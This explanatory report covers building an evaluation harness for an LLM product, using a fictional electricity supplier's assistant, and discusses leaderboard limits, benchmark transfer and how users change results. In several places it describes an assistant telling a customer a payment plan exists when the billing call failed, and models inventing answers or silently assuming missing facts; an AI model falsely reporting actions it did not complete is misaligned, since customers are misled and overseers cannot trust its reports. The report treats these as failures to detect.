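# Building an LLM evaluation harness around a product's users, risks and workflows

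## What a product evaluation harness is

A product evaluation harness is the set of test cases, scoring methods, test-running software and decision rules that a team uses to judge whether a product built on a large language model (LLM) is fit to release. An LLM is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. If that text ends in a question, the continuation is usually an answer. The same question can produce different answers on different runs, and many wordings can be equally right. Ordinary software tests, which check for one exact output per input, can therefore cover only part of what the product does.

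Customers rarely deal with a model by itself. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, treats the model as the engine and the AI system as the complete product around it. In customer service, that product typically has a system prompt, which contains the team's standing instructions and reaches the model before the customer's message. It typically also has retrieval, which searches company documents and adds the results to the model's input. It may have tools, which are functions in other software that the model can call, such as one that looks up a balance. Customers use the product through an interface, often just a chat window.

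### The electricity assistant

The rest of this report uses a fictional electricity supplier's chat assistant as its example. The assistant answers account questions and sets up payment plans. Of its 100,000 monthly conversations, 80,000 are with customers writing in English, 15,000 are with customers writing in another language, and 5,000 are with vulnerable customers, who are in payment difficulty or dependent on powered medical equipment. The supplier counts vulnerable customers separately whatever language they write in, so the three groups do not overlap. Each is a user group, a part of the user population for which the team reports results separately. The team does this because an assistant that failed every vulnerable customer but served everyone else perfectly would still succeed in 95% of conversations.

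A workflow is the sequence of steps by which a user gets a job done with the product, including what happens after the answer. The assistant has four:

- **Billing question:** the customer wants to know what they owe, or why the amount changed.
- **Moving home:** the customer needs the old account closed and a new one opened, without paying for someone else's electricity in between.
- **Payment plan:** the customer wants to spread a debt over instalments, and the assistant creates the plan in the supplier's billing system.
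- **Power cut:** the customer wants to know whether the supplier has found the fault and when the supply will return. For someone on a home ventilator the question is more urgent than that.

Suppose a customer owes an electricity supplier £240 and asks to pay it off gradually. The conversation can go wrong in many ways even if the model interprets the request correctly and writes clear, polite English. The system prompt may contain a limit on instalments that the supplier dropped last year. Retrieval may return an old policy document, which the model then summarises accurately. The billing system may time out, and if the connecting code passes back an empty result instead of an error, the assistant may announce a plan that does not exist. A phone screen may cut off the line with the first payment date. Even when everything on the screen is right, the customer may think the plan now covers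 all their electricity, cancel the direct debit for current bills and fall further behind.

A stronger model might notice the empty result, but it could do nothing about the cut-off line. Singapore AISI describes the same shift in general terms: a fault that appears as a made-up historical fact in a general-purpose model can appear as a made-up refund policy in a customer-service chatbot, and as a wrong refund or a false claim of having done something in a product that can take actions.

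### Testing the model and testing the product

Model-level evaluation tests a language model by itself, usually on shared public tasks. Product-level evaluation tests the complete system (model, prompts, retrieval, tools and interface) for its intended use. This distinction follows *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), which also includes the context of use in the product level. The paper reports interviews with nineteen practitioners about how they evaluate LLM products.

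Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach evaluation to engineers and product managers, illustrate the difference with an order-cancellation agent in hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a long list of questions and answers. (An agent is a system in which the model chooses and carries out actions.) A customer asks the agent to cancel an order. The team can then check, one by one, whether the agent

1. chose the cancellation tool,
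2. passed it the right order number,
3. received a successful response, and
4. changed the order's status before telling the customer that the order was cancelled.

It should also check that the customer had approved the cancellation, because a tool call can be technically valid without being authorised. Husain and Shankar contrast this kind of evaluation with two well-known benchmarks, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and Terminal-Bench (complex command-line work). High scores on these give little information about the cancellation agent, because the benchmarks have no access to the shop's order system.

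Here, a benchmark means a fixed public test, and a leaderboard ranks models by their benchmark scores or by users' votes. Both can help a team find a promising model to start from, but a ranking can mislead when its tasks and users differ from the product's. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) makes a similar distinction. The company's researchers run "frontier evals" on its models, while its internal teams have built dozens of "contextual evals" for particular products and workflows.

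Sources use evaluation terms differently. "Evals" alone can mean public benchmarks, standard numerical scores or tests of one's own application, as OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* points out. The US standards institute NIST (2025) uses "model testing" for putting a prepared set of prompts to a whole application, which can be product-level work by the definitions here.

### The parts of a harness, followed through one case

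A harness has six parts: a decision, cases, a runner, scorers, a report and a release rule.

The decision comes first because it determines what evaluators need to find out. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, asks evaluators to begin with why they are evaluating, since the purpose shapes every later choice, including how they report the results. Suppose the electricity supplier has a new version of the assistant, with a newer model and a revised system prompt, and must decide whether to put it live for all three user groups. If the question were instead which of two models costs less to run, most of the cases below would be unsuitable.

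A case consists of a starting situation, the user's side of the conversation and a statement of what counts as success. For the customer with the £240 debt, the case specifies a test account in that state and an opening message in which the customer explains that they cannot pay the whole bill. It also specifies that the customer will accept six instalments of £40. Success means that a plan with those amounts exists afterwards, that the customer agreed to it before the assistant created it, and that the assistant's last message describes it correctly. Because the customer is in payment difficulty, the case belongs to the vulnerable group.

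The runner is the software that runs the case on the complete assistant. It resets the test account, connects the assistant to a safe copy of the billing system, sends the customer's messages and stores the trace. A trace is the full record of one session, including its messages, retrieved documents, tool calls and outputs. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends a clean environment for every attempt. If yesterday's test left a payment plan on the account, a check that a plan exists will pass today even if the assistant created nothing.

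Scorers turn the trace and the state of the test systems into judgements. Anthropic distinguishes what an agent wrote from the outcome. If a flight-booking agent says it has made a booking, the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. Anthropic's example of a refund for a frustrated customer uses several scorers. Code checks that the ticket is resolved, the refund was processed and was no more than $100, the agent verified the customer's identity, and the conversation took at most ten turns. A model judge, a language model that scores another system's output, assesses whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and relied on the policy it had looked up.

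For the electricity case, one piece of code checks for a £240 plan in six equal instalments, and another checks the order of events in the trace. A model judge assesses whether the assistant explained what happens after a missed instalment. Suppose the billing system timed out but the assistant told the customer that the plan was in place. The judge may well pass the explanation because it was clear and kind, but the case fails because the code finds no plan.

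The report lists this failure with the other results under vulnerable customers, payment plans, and actions announced but not carried out, which helps whoever has to fix it. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, distinguishes output testing, which treats the application as a black box, from component testing, which examines its parts when the output is unsatisfactory. Here, output testing shows that the plan is missing, and testing the billing connection separately would probably reveal the cause.

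The last component is the release rule, which sets the conditions under which a version may go live. The team writes it before running the tests, because one failure among several hundred cases is easy to explain away when a launch is close. The supplier's rule might block release if the assistant announces a payment plan that is missing from the billing system in even one test case. Singapore AISI recommend identifying failures of this kind, which are unacceptable however well the system does overall, and fixing and retesting until they are gone. Another company could reasonably set different conditions. IMDA reject a universal baseline because a medical diagnosis application and a general enquiry service need different levels of accuracy, and they leave each organisation to set its own.

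"Evaluation harness" also has a narrower meaning, which many engineers will think of first. The research group EleutherAI maintains a library called the Language Model Evaluation Harness, described in its *Evaluating LLMs* as a way to test different language models on the same inputs with the same code. This consistency matters because scores can depend heavily on prompt style. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) reports that Mixtral-8x7B scored 56.7% on a set of multiple-choice questions with one common prompt style and 81.3% with another. The library sets sensible defaults for such details, but its developers deliberately take no position on which benchmarks matter. Anthropic also uses "evaluation harness" for the infrastructure that runs and grades tests. It calls the software that lets a model act an "agent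 harness", which is part of what is being tested. This report uses "evaluation harness" in the wider sense, which includes the decision and the release rule. A benchmark library gives a team a runner and some scorers, but the team still has to work out what its customers need.

### Construct, measurement, metric and pass mark

The scorers and the release rule depend on choices that people tend to confuse. Van der Maden and colleagues separate four. The construct is the quality a team wants to assess, such as accuracy or appropriate tone. A measurement is a procedure for observing it, such as a database check, a user rating or an expert's opinion. A metric is a rule that turns observed behaviour into a number. An expert's written opinion is therefore a measurement but not a metric, while the share of conversations that the expert passes is a metric. The criterion, which this report calls the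 pass mark, is the value of the metric that counts as good enough. In their example, accuracy is the construct, the F1 score is the metric, and "F1 above 0.95" is the criterion.

The F1 score suits tasks in which a system has to pick out certain items. It combines precision, the share of the system's picks that are right, with recall, the share of the right items that it picked:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

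Suppose the electricity assistant has to recognise customers who depend on medical equipment, and the test contains 50 of them. It flags 45 customers, 40 of them correctly. Precision is 40/45, or 0.89, recall is 40/50, or 0.80, and F1 is 0.84, well short of the 0.95 pass mark. But F1 gives the same weight to a false alarm as to a missed customer, and the assistant missed ten customers with medical equipment. The supplier should care about those misses, and recall alone would be a better metric for them. The mathematics doesn't determine the pass mark either, because, as van der Maden and colleagues observe, a threshold embeds a view about what performance is acceptable.

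A mismatch between construct and measurement is harder to spot, because the scores can still look excellent. Helpfulness could be measured by task completion, satisfaction scores or quality ratings, and each misses something. For example, a customer who has been wrongly told that a payment plan is in place would probably give the conversation five stars.

### Before release and after it

Offline evaluation runs on stored or simulated cases before release, while online evaluation uses live traffic. The £240 example was entirely offline. Husain and Shankar describe the offline sets that teams run at each change as small and purpose-built, often a hundred examples or a little more, covering core features, past bugs and known edge cases. For online evaluation, a team samples live traces and scores them afterwards, which is harder because there is usually no reference answer to compare them with.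 Anthropic also note that problems found this way have already reached users.

In an offline test, the supplier can force the billing system to time out and see what the assistant writes next. To learn how many of its 100,000 monthly conversations run into a timeout, the supplier has to look at live traffic. When live traces reveal a failure that nobody had imagined, hamel.dev recommends adding representative examples to the offline set, so that the next version has to pass them before it reaches any customer.

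## What public leaderboards can and cannot tell you before a release

The electricity supplier's new version contains a newer model, and the team very likely consulted a leaderboard when choosing it. Whether that ranking can also support the release depends on three things. The score should be sound, meaning that it reflects what the leaderboard sets out to measure, with little effect from luck or manipulation. The ranking should also transfer, so that models that do well on the public test also do well on questions about billing and payment plans. Finally, the ranking should be the right kind of evidence, and even a sound one that transfers may not be, because it covers models while a release decision concerns a whole product. Extra votes or cleaner questions can fix an unsound score, but not the other two problems.

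### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is the best-known leaderboard that relies on users' votes. A visitor types any prompt, reads two answers from models whose names Arena hides, and votes for the better one or for a tie. Arena then fits a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that is also common in sports rankings. It gives every model a score, chosen so that the gap between two scores predicts how often voters will prefer one model to the other. Leaving ties aside, if the two scores are A and B,

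chance that voters prefer the first model = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B − A) ÷ 400))

A lead of 100 points therefore means that voters prefer the leader 64% of the time, but the gaps at the top are much smaller. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on the rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家, puts Claude Fable 5 first overall for the week to September 6, 2026, with 1507 points (±5). Claude Opus 4.6 on its high setting had 1505 (±4), at half the price per word processed. Kimi K3 Max was twelfth with 1489, and by the formula voters would still prefer it to the leader about 47% of the time. IT之家 advises readers to treat gaps within the margin of error as ties, and adds that the votes reflect users' preferences and are not an absolute test of ability.

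### Private variants and the best of ten

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) make the fullest criticism of Arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They combined records of two million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. The paper discloses that several of them work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. They found that companies could test unreleased versions of a model under code names, and that the scores of versions the companies dropped stayed private. Between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, Meta had 27 such versions on the main leaderboard. Google had ten, and academic laboratories had none.

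Private testing can inflate a score through luck alone. Suppose a company submits ten equally good variants and keeps only the highest score. Each measured score is the true score plus some luck, and the standard error is the typical size of that luck, so the highest score is the luckiest one. If the luck is normally distributed, each score has a 93.3% chance of staying below a level 1.5 standard errors above the true score. The chance that all ten stay below it is 0.933 to the tenth power, or about 50%. The best of ten therefore has an even chance of being at least 1.5 standard errors too high, and its average excess is 1.54 standard errors.

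The excess grows slowly with the number of variants and shrinks as the number of votes increases. A published margin is about two standard errors, so ±20 points means a standard error of about 10.

| Equally good variants tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors | In points, with a margin of ±20 | In points, with a margin of ±5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 | 4 |
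| 27 | 2.00 | 20 | 5 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 | 6 |

Singh and colleagues also tested this on Arena itself by submitting two copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B without revealing that they were identical. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company still benefits from the noise if it can publish only the higher score.

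The size of the gain is disputed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical objection, points out that the simulation conflates picking a variant that got lucky with picking one that is truly better. Arena has the stronger argument about luck. Its own simulation, which starts from real votes, put the effect of luck at around 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. That agrees with the arithmetic above, since 3,000 votes should give a standard error of roughly 5 points, and 11 points is about 2.25 standard errors. The excess also shrinks as new votes arrive, to about a tenth of its original size once nine-tenths of a model's votes date from after its selection.

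Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of Aya Vision 32B, both serious candidates for release. The versions scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Arena thinks a good benchmark should help companies find their best model, but these scores show which variant Arena's voters like best, and that may not be the one that handles a disputed bill best.

The model ranked on a public leaderboard can differ from the one released, as happened with Llama 4. In a statement republished by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), Arena's operators said Meta should have made clear that its ranked model, an "experimental" Llama 4 Maverick, was customised for human preference. They then added the publicly downloadable version to the leaderboard separately. A supplier that chose Llama 4 for its original rank would have installed a different model from the one people voted for.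 Willison also complained that Arena, in replying to the paper, skipped its most interesting point: if companies can leave their weaker scores unpublished, they have a reason to game the ranking, and everyone else loses information about how well those companies are doing.

### Who gets the voters' data

Every comparison also gives the model's provider a real user's prompt, which it can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) shared 29.7%. They counted fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%, which brings the total for open models to 38.6%. Arena objected that their paper undercounted open models, but its own figure of 40.9% is close to that total. It was responding to a claim that the share was 8.8%.

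To test how much Arena data helps, the researchers fine-tuned (further trained) a model on different mixtures of examples. When the share of Arena data rose from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. It gained little on other tasks. Arena reasonably objected that ArenaHard uses a model judge instead of human voters, so the result does not carry over directly to its own ranking. For a product team, though, the small gain on other tasks matters more, because a company can evidently improve a model's results on Arena-style prompts without improving it much at anything else.

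Arena has since changed some of its practices. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on April 30, 2026, still allows providers to test several variants before release and receive the results privately, and Arena still shares conversation data with them. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to get a score. If it collected votes before release, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Gemini 3.8 Flash, in eighth place, still had that label in September. These rules limit the effect of luck fairly well, provided that readers notice the label, but they don't stop a company from tuning a model to Arena's voters. The provider may also choose the system prompt for the test, which the supplier will replace with its own.

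The operator has changed too. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue. According to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (HedgeCo.Net, October 2026), the company now also measures factuality and tool use, and has released an Alignment Index of how AI can deviate from human values in real use. A "score on Arena" may therefore refer to any of several measures, so a team should check which list it comes from.

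### When the scoring rule decides the order

Benchmarks without voters avoid these problems, but someone must decide how to combine hundreds of results into one number. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares two benchmarks, GSO and SWE-fficiency, in which agents must make existing software run faster. Both benchmarks compare the agent's speed-up on each task with that of a reference solution.

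GSO counts the share of tasks on which the agent at least matches the reference. SWE-fficiency divides the agent's speed-up by the reference speed-up, sets any ratio below 0.001 to 0.001, and takes the harmonic mean:

score = number of tasks ÷ sum of (1 ÷ ratio)

The harmonic mean divides the number of tasks by a sum. A task on which the agent matches the reference adds 1 to that sum, and a complete failure can add 1,000. An agent that matches the reference on 497 of SWE-fficiency's 498 tasks and fails the last one completely would score 498 ÷ (497 + 1,000), or 0.33, compared with 1 for matching every reference. GSO's rule would give the same agent 99.8%.

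Real rankings also change with the scoring rule. Eight agents appear on both leaderboards, and the two official rankings order 9 of the 28 pairs differently. The agent running GPT-5 was seventh on GSO and second on SWE-fficiency. When Chen and colleagues rescored the SWE-fficiency results by GSO's rule, the rank correlation between the two leaderboards (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation, −1 for the reverse) rose from 0.45 to 0.76. The scoring rule therefore seems to account for a good part of the disagreement and the tasks for the rest, although eight agents are too few to measure the shares exactly. In a separate check, the researchers kept the harmonic mean but limited how much one failure could lower an agent's score, and six of the eight agents changed places.

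Neither rule is wrong, and the supplier might well prefer the harsher one, since it wants to block a release over a single missing payment plan. But it should know which rule produced the ranking. If a benchmark publishes results for each task, the supplier can apply its own rule to them.

### Whether a ranking transfers to other work

Predictive validity is how well results on a test predict results outside it. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, measured it for four well-known common-sense benchmarks and a revised version of each. They ran 23 models on these benchmarks and on eight other tasks that should need common sense, such as recognising sarcasm, understanding indirect requests and following a physical process. If the benchmarks had high predictive validity, the models would rank in much the same order on them as on the other tasks.

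Model rankings on the benchmarks mostly did not match rankings on the tasks. A model's rank among the 23 typically differed by six to seven places between a benchmark and a task. Random shuffling would give an average difference of 7.7 places ((23² − 1) ÷ (3 × 23)), so the benchmarks predicted task rankings only slightly better than chance. The top three on a benchmark and the top three on a task shared about one model or fewer on average.

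Those figures may not apply directly to a choice made in late 2026. The models were open-weight ones from 2022 to 2024, including Llama 3, Gemma 2 and OPT, and none had more than 72 billion parameters. The researchers scored every task as multiple choice, using the probability the model gave to each option, which is quite different from testing it in conversation. Several tasks were also small, one with only 31 items, and noise in a small test pushes correlations towards zero, so transfer may have been better than it looks. However, the models ranged from very small to fairly large, which should make them easier to rank than today's leaders, whose scores differ by only a few points.

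*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that tested whether complete agents' scores on public tasks carried over to hidden ones. The tasks came from industrial maintenance, such as diagnosing faults and writing work orders, and teams entered a planning track, an execution track or both. Teams could see their scores on 11 public scenarios. The organisers then ran each team's best entry on 11 hidden scenarios involving unfamiliar types of equipment.

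For planning, the rank correlation between public and hidden scores was 0.69 across 20 entries. Public rank was informative, but scores fell by an average of 11 percentage points in the hidden round. For execution, the correlation was −0.13 across 13 entries. The public leader dropped from 8 of 11 scenarios to 5, while two teams rose from 5 to 7.

The execution correlation is negative, but *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) gives it an interval from about −0.64 to +0.45 and calls the result only suggestive. By the standard approximation, the planning correlation could lie between about 0.36 and 0.87. With 11 scenarios, each success or failure changes a team's score by about nine percentage points, so a little luck can reorder the ranking. The execution result shows that this public ranking gave the teams no usable evidence about the hidden round, but not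 that public rankings are useless.

Other comparisons find much better transfer. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* cites an analysis of six varied agent benchmarks in which the rank correlations between benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard has a 98.6% correlation with Arena. This is less surprising because ArenaHard's prompts come from Arena, but it shows that a cheap fixed test can stand in for an expensive one when both use the same kind of tasks.

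Gevers and Daelemans also found one strong correlation, of 0.88, between WinoGrande, in which a model must work out what an ambiguous word refers to, and a task about characters who hold false beliefs. WinoWhat, a paraphrased version of WinoGrande, had a correlation of only 0.35 with the same task, so the exact wording seems to matter a great deal. General ability may also explain part of the link, because a benchmark of mathematics and logic predicted the false-belief task too. None of the correlations in the study remained statistically significant once the researchers controlled for model size, model family and other benchmarks, though 23 models are a weak basis for that test. A team choosing a model can use a forecast whether it comes from common sense or general strength, but it may learn little from a benchmark labelled "social reasoning" about how a model will work for its customers,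 beyond the fact that the model is strong overall.

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* proposes ranking systems partly by how well their positions hold up on new tasks, on other types of equipment and when the questions are reworded. It is a position paper without new controlled experiments, and its proposed formula still lacks fixed weights. But the idea is sound, because a leaderboard that published such checks would give a buyer some grounds for expecting the ranking to hold elsewhere.

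### What no ranking of models can settle

Every entry in the maintenance contest ran the same model, Llama 3 70B, but the 11 teams that completed both tracks finished with overall scores between 39 and 57 out of 100. A leaderboard of models would list them all on a single line and so would not show these differences. When the organisers examined the code of the stronger execution entries, they found that the teams had mostly added safeguards around the agents, such as catching bad intermediate results and falling back to another route.

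*Beyond Static Leaderboards* summarises a smaller experiment in which researchers tested Llama 4 Maverick on ten maintenance scenarios with two retrieval designs. When the system searched its documents once, accuracy was 50% to 68% and an answer took 9 to 20 seconds. Letting the model search repeatedly raised accuracy to about 90%, but an answer then took around two minutes. A maintenance engineer might accept that wait, but a customer asking about a power cut in a chat window probably would not. A score for Llama 4 Maverick alone would not show this trade-off between accuracy and speed. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, reviewed 164 scholarly works along with practitioners' records and found that in software development, too, many apparent model failures begin elsewhere in the system, and improvements to one layer often do not improve the final result.

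A ranking also only compares models with each other, whereas a release needs an absolute standard. The best of 20 models may still be unfit for a task, and the twelfth may be more than good enough. Suppose the supplier's assistant runs the top-ranked model and, in one conversation out of 200, announces a payment plan that does not exist. The ranking can't show whether that error rate is acceptable, and under the supplier's release rule it is not.

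Average scores can hide failures even in very strong models. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will be right five times in a row only 86% of the time, so users may regularly complain about a model with a high score.

Models also differ in how often they guess instead of declining to answer. Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, one gives 24 wrong answers and declines 16 times, while the other gives 2 wrong answers and declines 38 times. A ranking by accuracy would show a tie, but for a customer on a ventilator who asks whether their electricity will go off, an invented answer is far worse than "I don't know". A published guessing rate would give the supplier a reason to test for this, but it may not predict how the assistant will behave, because the assistant answers from company documents and may guess much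 less or much more when it has them. The supplier can find out by removing the relevant document from a test and checking whether the assistant makes up a policy.

### Drawing up a shortlist

Leaderboards are still worth consulting. They are free to read and draw on far more evidence than a team could gather alone: Claude Fable 5's score in September was based on 27,189 votes. Singh and colleagues criticize Arena but credit it with filling a gap, because multiple-choice tests had stopped reflecting what people ask models to do. Large score differences deserve attention. A model 200 points behind the leader would lose about three comparisons out of four, and the supplier can reasonably leave it out unless it is much cheaper or has some other advantage.

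Small differences in leaderboard scores should not decide which model the supplier chooses. The supplier could treat the top dozen models as roughly equal and narrow them down by price, speed, languages and where the provider stores customer data. The shortlist should include a few models from further down, since the top three on one test are often not the top three on another. After that, the team no longer needs the public ranking and runs each shortlisted model in the complete assistant, on cases that include its own past conversations.

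Before a public score influences even the shortlist, the team should ask:

- **Which version earned it?** The name, effort setting and system prompt should match what the supplier can buy and intends to run. Llama 4 Maverick failed this check in 2025.
- **How large is the lead compared with the margin of error?** A preliminary score deserves extra caution, especially if the provider tested many variants. The number of variants is often impossible to find out.
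- **Who wrote the tasks, and who judged the answers?** Arena's visitors bring their own questions and choose the answer they prefer. They cannot look in the supplier's billing system to see whether a payment plan exists.
- **What does one bad failure cost?** Depending on the scoring rule, it may barely change the total or dominate it. Task-by-task results allow the supplier to recalculate the ranking with the costs that matter to its customers.
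- **Has anyone compared the score with results on similar work?** The comparison should cover recent models and enough of them to mean something. With only five models, even a rank correlation of 0.9 falls short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

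## Describing the users and their workflows

The electricity supplier now has a shortlist of models to try in its assistant. Before writing test cases, it needs to know who its customers are and what they do with the assistant's answers, because differences between users can change the results about as much as the choice of model.

### How much users change the results

The best evidence comes from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK written descriptions of an illness and asked which conditions might explain it and what care to seek, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. They collected 600 responses from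 each group and compared them with doctors' answers.

When given the full description directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. The models chose the right level of care in 56.3% of cases, while people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

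The transcripts show two separate failures. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because users left out information. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and only seven of those 16 users added more later. Users then named a relevant condition at least 30 percentage points less often than the models had. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and users were not good at choosing between them. A test that ended with the model's answer would miss this second failure.

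The models in this study date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were also imagining their symptoms. But *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in late 2026 with simulated users. It took 74 tasks on websites, such as ordering food or comparing products, and varied only who was asking. A language model played 44 characters, phrasing each task in the character's words and answering the agent's questions. Across nine agents, including ones running GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, average task completion fell from 0.689 with the original instructions to 0.441 with the characters' requests.

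Scores were 0.504 for expert characters and 0.402 for older ones. Within a single model, the best-served and worst-served groups differed by 0.10 to 0.13. The best and worst models differed by 0.14 for experts and 0.16 for older characters. The ranking of models also changed. Gemini 3.8 Flash was near the top on the original instructions but seventh of nine for older characters.

Part of the fall comes from the scoring. In 11.2% of the cases that lost points, the character had asked the agent to stop before the final step, and the automatic checker counted the stop as a failure. In 59.9%, the agent acted on the character's request but got it wrong. The characters are invented, and Li and colleagues warn against applying the group differences to real populations.

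### Wording, missing facts and language

Studies that change only the wording of a request, but keep its facts, find much smaller effects. *Prompt Privilege in Large Language Models* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a model to rewrite medical exam questions in the style of people with low literacy. GPT-5.4-mini answered 82.4% of the rewritten questions correctly, compared with 83.4% of the original questions when they came with expert prompting instructions. In *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026), GPT-5.5 scored 91.1% on reasoning problems in standard American English and 88.0% on the same problems in African American English.

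Fluency matters in a similar way. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) gave 34 open-weight models writing requests in more and less fluent English. A one-point difference on a four-point scale for a single aspect of fluency, such as organisation or vocabulary, was associated with a change of 0.04 to 0.14 points in answer quality on a five-point scale. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a gain of about 0.21 points. Differences this small still matter if they always affect the same customers, but they are much smaller than the losses in the medical study.

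Real users also leave out facts. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) examined the logs of three junior researchers who used a research agent for two weeks. In 176 of 203 cases, the final version of a question contained information missing from the first. Three people are a tiny sample, but they were trained to ask questions. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) points out that people without a lawyer may omit a fact because they don't know it matters, and cites an experiment in which models silently assumed the missing details 41.1% of the time. A customer who asks to spread a £240 debt may not mention that someone in the home uses a ventilator. The supplier's test messages should omit such facts too.

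How much a user's language affects an agent's success depends on which parts of the system are in that language. Nguyen, Adila and colleagues (2026), in *SEATauBench*, tested customer-service agents in Mandarin, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian and Filipino. The average success rate was 0.62 in English and 0.61 when only the conversation was in another language. It fell to 0.51 when the tools, policies and database were in that language as well. The electricity assistant would keep its English policies and billing system, so it resembles the conversation-only setting. The one-point loss in that setting may be an underestimate, because *J-tau* (2026), a similar benchmark in Japanese, criticises *SEATauBench* for relying mainly on machine translation, which it says makes the conversations unnatural.

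A product can serve some users worse because of a single step in the workflow. Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues (2026) simulated 4,500 customer-service phone calls for *τ-Multilingual*. Voice agents did almost as well in Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi as in English, but their task completion rate was 14.7 percentage points lower in Korean and 8.4 points lower in Mandarin. Much of the loss came from the identity check. In the systems that the researchers tested repeatedly, agents found the customer's record in 81% to 85% of English calls and 26% to 56% of Korean ones. Korean callers gave their family name first, and the agents often entered it as the given name. Text-based systems completed 82.0% of the Korean tasks and voice systems 40.9%, so a chat assistant may avoid most of this problem, although the text and voice systems ran different models. A team that recorded only "weaker in Korean"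 might look for a model with better Korean instead of fixing how the agent enters names.

### Writing the population description

The description starts with everyone who types into the chat window. For the supplier, that includes account holders and people writing on their behalf, such as adult children, carers and debt advisers. Those writing for someone else may not have the account number or the authority to agree to a plan.

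The description also covers people who don't use the product but are affected by it. One product in the interviews by van der Maden and colleagues transcribes conversations between clinicians and patients. The clinician uses it, but an error that reverses a diagnosis harms the patient. In the electricity example, the person on the ventilator may not be the account holder. Call-centre staff have to deal with the assistant's mistakes, and a new tenant may receive the previous tenant's bill.

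The team then lists the differences between users that could change a result or make a failure more serious. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, a set of questions for teams that use model judges, also put this early: they ask about known risks and effects on different populations before they ask about scoring criteria. The supplier's list might look like this:

| Difference | How it could change the result | What the supplier does |
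|---|---|---|
| Language | The identity check fails, or a billing term loses its meaning | Reports a separate group |
| Payment difficulty | The customer accepts instalments they cannot afford | Reports under vulnerable customers |
| Dependence on medical equipment | A slow or wrong answer in a power cut becomes dangerous | Reports under vulnerable customers |
| Dialect and fluency | The assistant misreads the request | Varies the wording of test messages |
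| Knowledge of billing | The customer omits facts or confuses a debt plan with a direct debit | Varies what test messages leave out |
| Disability | A screen reader reads a table of instalments in the wrong order | Watches disabled customers use the product |
| Urgency | The customer reads only the first line | Puts time pressure into some cases |

The report should show results separately for a group of users if what sets them apart could plausibly matter and the supplier can tell who belongs to the group. The team can include other differences between users in the test cases and examine those differences when something fails. If the report has too many groups, each will have too few cases to show anything.

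### Where the information comes from

Logs show what customers write, in their own spelling, and how often each kind of request occurs, but not what happened afterwards. If a conversation stops after the assistant's second message, the customer may have been satisfied or may have given up and phoned. Logs from an existing chat also omit customers who never opened it.

Support tickets record some of what happened next, but only when the customer noticed a problem and had the energy to complain. Someone who believes they have a payment plan that doesn't exist won't raise a ticket until the debt letter arrives. Interviews can explain why people did what they did, though people forget details, and volunteers are often more confident than other users. Watching someone use the assistant on their own phone reveals things nobody would think to report, such as a payment date cut off on the screen.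 But it is slow, and people read more carefully when watched.

The supplier has to look for customers who gave up. It can count those who opened a chat and phoned within a day, then call some of them. It can also compare the chat with other channels. If 15% of chats but 22% of calls about debt are in languages other than English, the chat is probably losing those customers, and its logs understate how many of them need help. Debt advice charities will know people who have stopped contacting the supplier at all.

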